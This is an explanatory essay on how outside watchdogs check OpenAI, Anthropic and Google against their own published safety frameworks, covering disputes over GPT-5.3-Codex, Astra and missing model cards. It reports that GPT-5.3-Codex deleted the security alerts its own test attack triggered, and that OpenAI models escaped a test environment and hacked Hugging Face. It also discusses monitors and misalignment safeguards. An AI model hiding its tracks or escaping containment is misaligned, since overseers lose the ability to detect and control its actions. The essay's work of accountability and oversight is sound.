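# Holding AI Labs to Their Own Published Safety Frameworks

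## Safety frameworks and the outsiders who check them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and says what it will do when a model develops them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with the Frontier Safety Framework. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.

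The companies wrote these rules themselves, and until 2026 no American law required them to follow the rules. A few outsiders have done most of the checking of the labs' conduct against the rules: Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that scored the labs; the Midas Project, a small nonprofit; and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

### From threshold to safeguard

The core of a framework is a set of if-then rules. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons was the ability to give serious help to someone with only basic scientific training who wanted to make one.

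The "then" is a set of safeguards, which Anthropic grades in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025). A model that crosses the weapons threshold needs ASL-3, which means tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), plus filters and monitoring to stop users from extracting weapons advice. If ASL-3 was not ready, Anthropic could use stopgaps that gave the same assurance. Without those, it had to hold the model back or pause, but it dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the RSP in February 2026.

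OpenAI's framework is similar. It rates a model "High" or "Critical" in each area of risk it tracks. A "High" rating calls for safeguards before release, and a "Critical" rating also calls for them during development. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and puts an early-warning alert below each one so that it has time to prepare.

In all three cases the lab itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its staff test the model for dangerous capabilities, compare the results with the threshold and publish a summary in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. If weak tests miss a dangerous capability, the framework never requires the safeguards tied to it.

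### From promise to law

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the three labs, promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, groups the promises under three outcomes, which are roughly that companies manage severe risks, are accountable for doing so, and are open about how they do it. The strictest promise is not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep its risks below the company's own thresholds. The companies also promised to follow the frameworks they published, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing whether they do. They kept the right to change their approach, provided they did so publicly and gave reasons.

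Some of the resulting frameworks gave companies ways out of their commitments. In its February 2025 version, Google warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, a condition that makes the protocols hard to violate.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned part of this into law. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework, follow it, and not mislead the public about it. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, so a watchdog that finds a breach can only point it out. The law lets developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, considers that a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write the best standards into law.

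It also means a company can choose which document the law will bind it to. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher, a critic writing for the Midas Project's newsletter, says in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this document is much thinner than the RSP and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties from the start of 2027, and the Illinois law is the first to require yearly independent audits, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

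### Why anyone should check

A lab should do what its safety framework commits it to do, because the framework lowers risk only if the lab acts differently because of it. Nobody outside the lab can rely on those commitments unless someone can check whether the lab kept them. This includes governments deciding whether to legislate and rival labs deciding whether to hold back their own models.

Stein-Perlman expanded on the point about rivals on his website, AI Lab Watch, in May 2024. Some precautions are burdensome and do little good if only one lab takes them. He proposed conditional commitments, in which each lab would promise to act if it got assurance that all the others would too, and would explain what could give it that assurance. The scheme needs someone to check the labs, and at the time hardly anyone did. Stein-Perlman remarked that same month that people mostly noted that Anthropic,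 OpenAI and Google had safety plans and other companies had none. They paid almost no attention to what the plans said or whether the labs were following them.

The labs are badly placed to check their own compliance alone. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original RSP, has described heavy pressure to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, although Karnofsky does not believe that the company made unreasonable calls as a result. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public learned of that summer's hacking failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta only because the companies chose to disclose them.

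However, if public shaming falls only on broken promises, it encourages labs to promise less. A company that makes many precise promises will break some of them and look worse than one that promises nothing. A commenter on *New page integrity*, the post that introduced AI Lab Watch's list of labs' integrity incidents, noted how short the Google DeepMind entry was. The list's compiler replied that OpenAI and Anthropic talk and promise more, which is good but leads to more lapses. He knew of no such incidents at xAI but warned readers not to infer that xAI was trustworthy.

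### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman launched the site in the spring of 2024 without funding or institutional backing. He says on the home page that he made it because he worries that powerful future AIs could cause an existential catastrophe. He listed actions that a lab could take against extreme risks, collected public information on what each lab was doing, and used it to score the labs. At the end of May 2024 he added a page, separate from the scorecard, that gathers the labs' commitments.

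The scorecard grades labs against Stein-Perlman's own view of what they should do, so a low score doesn't show that a lab broke a promise. He rebuilt it in May 2025 with seven weighted categories. Risk assessment carried the most weight (27%), followed by preventing "scheming" (21%), in which models pretend to share their developers' aims while working to gain power. In the version of 13 July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025) gave Anthropic 27% overall, Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%, with Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek at 5% or less. The highest score for risk assessment was Anthropic's 44%, and the highest for preventing scheming was DeepMind's 8%. No company scored above 5% for preparing to protect its models from the most capable attackers.

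Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, admitted that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. On the site, he called the scores and weights largely judgment calls. A reader, Anders Lindström, replied to the post that it was silly to give a score based on guesswork, and asked what 100% or 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman did not answer him, but he answered a milder comment from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic and wondered why the site had so many numbers if Stein-Perlman had doubts about them. Stein-Perlman wrote that the numbers were much better than nothing and than any existing substitute, and that more conservative designs would fail to convey real information.

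Lindström's objection seems right about small gaps, and nobody should read much into the six points between Anthropic and DeepMind. But the gap between 27% and 3% would still be large if the weights changed considerably. Readers who distrust the percentages can click through to the evidence behind each one.

Stein-Perlman's companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, bears more directly on the frameworks because it examines the tests used to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The main finding of his *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) was that the labs usually do not explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety. For example, OpenAI reported four biology tests of its model o3, which scored near the top of the scale on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on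 the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and did not state what result would have changed that conclusion.

He also complained about elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance. Anthropic scored its Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 24% on part of a test of AI research skills, though METR had earlier got 51% on the same part with the model's predecessor. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* records that Anthropic attributed the gap to "internal infrastructural differences" that made the scores not directly comparable. DeepMind recalculated one of its own scores to allow the model several attempts, which raised it from about 0.15 to about 0.72. These cases show that an outsider reading the system card often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, though they don't show that any model had.

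Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025.

### The Midas Project and Zvi Mowshowitz

The Midas Project, directed by Tyler Johnston, started in early 2024. It is funded by donations and relies mostly on unpaid volunteers. The group documents companies' backtracking and then publicly presses them to correct it, through employees and customers among others. Stein-Perlman, by contrast, has said that he was not trying to proclaim violations loudly.

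The Midas Project's first large check on the frameworks was the Seoul Tracker, which graded the sixteen signatories after the February 2025 deadline. The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, reports that six companies met the commitments in full, four did so in part and six fell short. Anthropic's B- was the highest grade, and six companies got an F. The grades combine whether a company published a framework, which is a matter of record, with how good the framework is, which is a matter of opinion. The Midas Project described the grades as "one opinionated take" that readers should not take too seriously.

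The group's continuing project is Watchtower, an online log of changes to AI companies' safety policies and of apparent violations. Each entry compares the company's conduct with the wording of its policy. Because the log is dated, it is more useful than a grade for finding out what a rule required on a given day. The staff also question the companies, as they did Google about a February 2026 update to its Gemini model, and Gallagher publishes the answers along with the accusations.

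Mowshowitz works alone and gives no scores. When a lab releases a major model or a new framework, he goes through the document in his newsletter, quoting long passages and commenting on each. His method suits disputes over a few words, such as whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both rejected the company's claim that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The method's weakness is that it depends on one person's judgment, though the quotations let others check it.

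### What a stricter rubric can and cannot do

Academic researchers have tried to leave less to judgment. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on eight promises they had made to the US government, most of them in 2023. They drew 30 yes-or-no indicators word for word from the text of the promises, such as whether the company has a program to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 pairs in all, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

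OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, and the mean was 53%. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero for securing their model weights.

A yes-or-no rubric avoids arbitrary weights but still requires judgment. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the pairs, but they were awarding about half the points and would have agreed about half the time by chance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the other limits. A company that did the work but did not disclose it scores zero, although with one exception the companies had never promised to publish such evidence. Companies that make no audio or image models passed the test on labelling AI-generated audio and images automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children for working with two child-safety groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection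 of some abuse.

OpenAI leads this ranking with 83% but scores 17% on AI Lab Watch. The two scores are compatible because Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had documented some step towards a loosely worded promise, while Stein-Perlman asked whether it was doing what he thinks extreme risks call for. A high score from Wang and colleagues can therefore reflect promises that were easy to keep. Neither assessment checked whether OpenAI was following its Preparedness Framework.

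*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies and found commitments so vague that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the current median. Because the commitments are vague, anyone who wants to show that a lab broke them has to examine them one by one and state clearly what the lab is accused of.

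### Deviation, missed commitment, revision

Critics use "breaking a commitment" for three different things, and each calls for different evidence.

A deviation is conduct that conflicts with the text of a framework as it stood at the time. For example, a lab deviates if its framework forbids releasing any "High" model before outside experts have attacked its safeguards, and it releases one in March but brings in the experts in April. To prove a deviation, a critic needs the framework's exact wording and information about what happened inside the lab, and the lab usually controls that information. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute concerns an alleged deviation.

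A missed commitment is a promised assessment or document that a lab delivers late or not at all. For example, a lab might promise a risk report within 30 days of each release and publish it after 90. Anyone can check this by comparing the dates. The missing risk tiers for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raise the same sort of question. If the promise is in the framework itself, the lapse also conflicts with the framework's text. It is still useful to name this kind of lapse separately, because the lab may have run the tests and installed the safeguards on time, even though the public cannot tell whether it did.

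A revision is a change to the framework's text, announced or not, after which the old rule no longer applies. Suppose a lab replaces "we will pause training" with "we will consider pausing" in June, then trains a model past the threshold in July. The lab has broken no rule in force, and the Seoul commitments allow such a change if the lab explains it publicly. But people who relied on the old commitment have still lost it. A critic needs a saved copy of the earlier text to catch an unannounced revision. If the lab had trained past the threshold in May, that would still be a deviation, because the new wording doesn't apply to earlier conduct.

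## Accusations that a lab broke a rule in force

An accuser needs the rule's wording at the time, evidence of what the lab did, proof that the model met the condition that triggers the rule, and a defensible reading of what the rule then required. OpenAI described its own conduct quite openly in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026, so most of the argument is about what the rule required.

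### The rule and the model

The rule in force was version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. For "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity, its main table requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". Misalignment means the model itself acts against its developers' intentions, as opposed to a user misusing it. Internal deployment is use by OpenAI's own staff, who may set a model to work on the company's code and systems.

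OpenAI itself decided that the model met the condition. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no definitive evidence of High cybersecurity capability but could not rule it out, and so treated the model as High as a precaution. GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model to pass the thresholds on all three of its cyber benchmarks, which cover professional hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. It completed 80% of the network scenarios, against 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that the rating was "activating the associated safeguards", and did not argue that a precautionary rating triggers less than the full set of duties.

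Under the framework, OpenAI shows that its safeguards are good enough by compiling a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the harm could occur, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges whether that is sufficient and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

OpenAI had monitored the behavior of its staff's coding models for about five months before the release, but asynchronously, so it did not check actions as the model took them. OpenAI wrote that the monitoring therefore did not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", though it did think the monitoring gave some evidence that the model had little tendency to misbehave. OpenAI could have argued in the card that other measures, such as its alignment training, met the High standard without the monitoring, but it did not.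 If the clause means what it appears to mean, OpenAI came close to admitting that it broke the rule.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI disputed this reading of the clause. In a note in the same part of the card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had intended to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for a serious attack without human direction. A spokesperson said that the model had not shown such autonomy on proxy tests, that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

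The framework gives this reading some support. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the column next to the safeguard, where OpenAI describes the harm that the safeguards are for. OpenAI warns there that a model with long-range autonomy that could get around sandboxes or monitoring might compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. Nothing else in that column concerns misalignment, so it is natural to suppose that OpenAI wrote the safeguard with autonomous models in mind. But the wording of the safeguard does not limit it to those models.

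Two other passages in the framework count against OpenAI. The separate entry on long-range autonomy already requires a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area. If the cybersecurity clause also applied only to autonomous models, it would add very little. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. That suggests OpenAI should present evidence of a lack of autonomy in a Safeguards Report, rather than cite it as a reason not to write one.

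The critics thought the wording was clear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be calling the criteria ambiguous to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project, which made the original accusation, argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before releasing the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, wrote that the passage "was not ambiguous" and that the policy as written was the right one. He reported that Adler investigated further and was not convinced either.

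In April 2025, ten months before the dispute, Stein-Perlman reviewed the new framework in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* and interpreted the clause much as the critics later did. He wrote that a High cyber rating triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but qualified this with "probably". His reading is useful because nobody had a stake in the answer at the time.

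The framework may bind OpenAI less than either side assumed. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, argue that the document does not guarantee any mitigation practices. The disputed clause appears in a column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and a company could argue that "guidelines" are not binding, though OpenAI has not done so. Elsewhere, the framework states that High systems are "required" to have effective safeguards before deployment.

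### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

If OpenAI is right about what it meant, it complied only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had no good way to find out. It acknowledged in the card that it had no robust tests for this ability and no settled threshold, and had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. OpenAI's own figures for that benchmark, which Mowshowitz quotes, rose from 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 77.3% for the new model, but without a threshold nobody can say what score would have been too high.

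The same card also contains contrary evidence. OpenAI wrote that the model's results in the simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise the model found a key in a log file, used it to get into the system that recorded security alerts, deleted the alerts its own attack had set off, and then completed the task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, observed the model making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis.

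None of this proves that the model met the framework's definition, which requires enough independence to carry out a High-level attack from start to finish, including tricking people where necessary. GPT-5.3-Codex failed three of the fifteen network scenarios, including the two hardest tests of evading defences and hijacking infrastructure. It also solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, an outside security company. The model could therefore have become more autonomous and still fallen short of the threshold.

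OpenAI's more awkward problem is that it handled the two uncertainties differently. It could not rule out High cyber capability, so it assumed that the model had it. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy either, but it assumed that the model lacked that capability. Mowshowitz praised the first decision and argued that the same rule should have governed the second. When Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, criticised Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4.6 as ad hoc, Calvin asked why the criticism did not apply at least equally to OpenAI's finding on autonomy. The inconsistency is not itself a deviation, since the framework leaves decisions about thresholds to "holistic judgment", but it weakens the claim that OpenAI would have complied on its own reading of the framework.

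The critics' reading of the text is more convincing than OpenAI's, which is strained but not absurd, and OpenAI probably did deviate from its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. Nobody with authority has ruled on the dispute, and Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. On the day of publication, her magazine, Fortune, changed the story's headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation and moved the company's denial higher up, but it kept the Midas Project's accusation in the story.

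A legal case would also have to establish which document the law enforces. OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in SB 53.

Almost all the evidence against OpenAI came from the company itself. Mowshowitz was uneasy that enforcing the rule would punish OpenAI for being honest about not meeting it. A vaguer card would have given the Midas Project much less evidence.

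### The Critical threshold in July 2026

OpenAI had promised to make its intended meaning explicit in future versions of the framework. Five months later, Fortune still listed protections against misalignment among the measures that a High cybersecurity rating is supposed to trigger. By then OpenAI had disclosed, in July 2026, that two of its models had escaped an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity, and the other was a more capable system that it had not released.

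Critics asked whether a model that could do this was already Critical. Under the framework, a model has Critical cyber capability if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. The framework requires OpenAI to respond by "halt[ing] further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

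Calvin told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, that the internal model looked "awfully like" it had met the criteria. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project also thought that, on a plain reading, it would meet them, since it had worked on its own over a weekend and chained several unknown flaws together. But he noted that the flaws might not have covered "all severity levels", and that the threshold might require something deeper, such as control over the core of an operating system. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

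Johnston's doubt applies only to the first definition, which also refers to "many" systems, while the incident involved one company. The second definition has no severity condition and fits the incident better. An accuser would still need to show that the attack method was new and the targets were well defended, and OpenAI held most of the evidence on both points. The company did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review involving outside advisers and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

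Johnston also returned to the February dispute, in which OpenAI had said that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need misalignment safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. He argued that the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly had it, "so where are the safeguards now". This accusation is stronger than the February one because it applies even under OpenAI's interpretation of the clause, but it still depends on what safeguards OpenAI had in place in July. It also does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February.

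On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, and was pausing some work on it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. A few days later, Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* that OpenAI had also tightened its restrictions on testing the model.

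If OpenAI had treated this uncertainty as it treated GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability in February, Astra would have counted as Critical from that day. The framework calls for a halt at that point, and OpenAI announced a partial pause. This may not have been a deviation, because the framework requires the halt only until OpenAI has specified what a Critical standard would be. If OpenAI had already done so by 7 August, it could keep developing the model as long as its safeguards reduced the risk enough, which another passage of the framework requires. An accuser would need to know when OpenAI settled those standards and what safeguards were in place while work continued.

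OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. By 18 August it was rewriting the document and had added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In February it had described its monitoring as inadequate for a Safeguards Report, so the extra monitoring was a step toward what the critics had wanted.

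OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the new restrictions included stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of its tool use. OpenAI also planned to open Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers first, according to its *Path to Astra*.

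The rating does not settle the July dispute. OpenAI calls Astra its first Critical model, so it must hold that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the Critical threshold. If the unreleased system was an early version of Astra, it may have reached the threshold before OpenAI acknowledged it, and the accusation would then depend on when that happened.

### Anthropic's lapses and a watchdog's mistake

Anthropic's lapses of 2024 were much smaller, and they were easier to prove because the company disclosed them itself that October, when it published version 2.0 of its RSP. The original RSP required a new round of evaluations every three months, and Anthropic had finished one round three days late, which was a deviation from the policy as well as a missed commitment. Anthropic also disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or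 taking the best of several attempts. And it had replaced the tasks that the RSP listed for testing autonomy without first changing the policy. It conceded that the old text, because of an "ambiguity", could be read as requiring such a change.

The three-day delay could be established without interpretation because the rule contained a number, but it mattered very little. Stein-Perlman doubted that Anthropic's testing drew out its models' full capabilities, but still thought it unlikely that better testing would have shown them crossing a threshold. OpenAI's clause dealt with a more serious question, whether the company was adequately guarding against a capable hacking model in its own systems, and was far more open to dispute.

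Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, disputed Anthropic's account of the replaced tasks and wrote that there had been no ambiguity. He had raised the issue with the company. On his reading, the original RSP set the ASL-3 threshold at a 50% success rate on the autonomy tasks, and Anthropic's report on Claude 3 Opus wrongly described that threshold as only a "yellow line", an early-warning score. He wrote that he would have called this a lie, except that the Anthropic staff he had explained it to genuinely seemed not to understand. He added that the model had not crossed the threshold and that the underlying issue was not huge.

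Evan Hubinger, who worked on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and had been involved in the update, replied in the comments that this was a difference in terminology. Staff used "yellow line" for the test score above which they could no longer rule out the dangerous capability, and "red line" for the capability itself. Stein-Perlman did not accept this at first.

Another commenter then checked the original policy and found that it was confusing but that Hubinger was basically right. One passage set the threshold at 50% on "the tasks", as if the policy had a fixed list. But the appendix described a class of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours and could be steps towards a model copying itself and surviving on its own, and the threshold was success on more than half of that class. The five tasks Anthropic had listed were a sample from the class, so the company could use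 them as a warning test without changing the threshold.

Stein-Perlman withdrew the charge, wrote "Mea culpa", and left the mistaken passage in a footnote. He later said he thought he had corrected the error everywhere he had repeated it in public. He kept his other criticisms of the new policy, including that its promise to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due did not guarantee one every six months.

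The commenter did not clear Anthropic completely. A warning should trigger well before a model reaches the danger threshold, and five tasks of the same difficulty make a poor test for that. A model that can do exactly half of such tasks will pass two or fewer out of a random five about half the time, so it could easily reach the threshold without triggering the warning. Counting a task as passed after one success in ten tries would make the test more cautious, but the commenter still thought Anthropic had either chosen a bad test or judged the tasks to be unusually easy without saying so.

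The withdrawn charge shows how a careful watchdog can go wrong, though a single case is little evidence of how often watchdogs do. Stein-Perlman knew the RSP well and had discussed the point with Anthropic's staff, but he was still too sure that a passage had only one possible meaning. He had also come close to accusing people of lying, which requires more evidence than accusing them of breaking a rule. Because he had named the documents and the threshold, other readers could check his reading and correct it.

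OpenAI's critics were just as confident in 2026 that the wording was unambiguous. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Mowshowitz had read the Midas Project's and Adler's accounts before giving his verdict. But the rest of the Preparedness Framework mostly makes OpenAI's reading harder to defend, whereas the rest of Anthropic's policy supported Anthropic's reading.

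## Assessments promised but late or missing

Outsiders can use public documents and dates alone to show that a lab missed a commitment, so labs seldom deny that a report is missing. They usually argue that the promise did not cover the model in question or that the report was not due yet.

A missing report is weak evidence that the lab skipped the tests. OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in early 2025 without a system card, but gave the newsletter Transformer some information about its safety testing on request. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, which mentions this, also points out that without a report, outsiders can't tell whether a lab did any testing.

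### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

In July 2023 the leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that a year later Stein-Perlman said they had repeatedly failed to keep them. OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excluded problems with its models. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments explicitly mentioned. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

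But Stein-Perlman also thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments. The language on bounties was so vague that even a bounty that excludes many model problems "arguably complies". That makes it hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise on bounties.

The promise to publish reports was more precise, covering "all new significant model public releases" more powerful than the industry's current frontier. The reports were to include adversarial testing results and safety evaluations, which would cover dangerous capabilities as far as the company could responsibly disclose them.

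Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with no model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, noted that the model almost certainly fell within the promise, because Google claimed it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson told them that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Google's head of product for Gemini gave TechCrunch a different reason, that the company considered the model an "experimental" release (quoted in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*).

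Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, three weeks after the model came out. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. A longer report appeared in late June. Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

Calling the model "experimental" is a poor defence, because the promise covered public releases and anyone could use the model for free. A better argument for Google is that the promise set no deadline, so a report three weeks late still meets its literal terms. But people need the report before the release to judge whether the model is safe to release.

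Outsiders could not tell from the delay whether Google had finished its tests. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports two possible explanations from Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank. The late card and its lack of key results suggested to him that Google had released the model before completing its testing. Alternatively, Google may have finished testing but had a new policy of withholding results until all its users had the model. Google's statement of 2 April contradicts the first explanation, but outsiders had no independent evidence to confirm the statement.

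In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they objected to the delay, the thin model card, and Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies had tested the model. Google answered that it was honouring its commitments and that testers including the UK AI Security Institute had checked Gemini 2.5. But it told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, which would have ruled out the "experimental" defence, and to publish its reports on a set timetable, which would have ended the argument about deadlines.

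OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card and had no plans to publish one. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" (excerpted in AllSides, 2025). This is a better defence than Google's because the White House promise applied only to models beyond the industry's frontier, and OpenAI's own reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. In a statement for the 2023 UK summit on AI safety, OpenAI had said that it evaluates "each new major model released for safety", but a company can test a model without publishing anything.

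OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had shown some risks below the level at which OpenAI would have withheld it. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside the company could tell whether the newer model had crossed that level. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, thought it added very little risk to that of models already on the market. He assumed OpenAI had run its usual checks, but wrote, "I don't know." He warned that a faster and cheaper model can make some harmful uses practical for the first time. The precedent bothered him most, since OpenAI had not offered even one sentence saying it had run its tests and found no new risks.

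### Gemini 3 Deep Think

The promises in those two cases came from outside the labs' safety frameworks, but in February 2026 critics turned to Google's own framework. Version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) provides for a risk assessment when Google first releases a new frontier model, and requires another if a later version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

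On 12 February Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini uses far more computing power on a hard question. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports that the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Google published no safety results with the update. For an earlier version of Deep Think, released in August 2025, it had published them in the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). That card described a comprehensive review under the framework, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*.

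Gallagher compares the 84.6% with the 31.1% that Gemini 3 Pro scored without Deep Think. A fairer baseline is the previous version of Deep Think, which scored 45.1% at a hundred times Gemini 3 Pro's cost, according to figures in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. The score still almost doubled, which would be hard to call immaterial, and Google's framework lists reasoning benchmarks among the evidence Google uses to decide whether a new assessment is necessary.

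When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" confirming that the model was safe to launch. According to Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google's corrected position was that its framework did not require the extra tests, but that it had run them and would share them shortly. Mowshowitz was glad that Google had run the tests but found both its argument and the delay unacceptable.

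Noam Brown of OpenAI thought the critics were focusing on the wrong problem. He argued that a model's ability now depends on how much computing power it uses to answer, and that outsiders could already push existing models beyond Deep Think by spending more. He wanted labs to account for that when they first test a model. Mowshowitz, who at the time believed Google had changed only the software around the model, replied that Google had a duty to the public to run tests either way. If users could already build something as good as Deep Think, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with such software from the start; if not, the new software needed its own tests.

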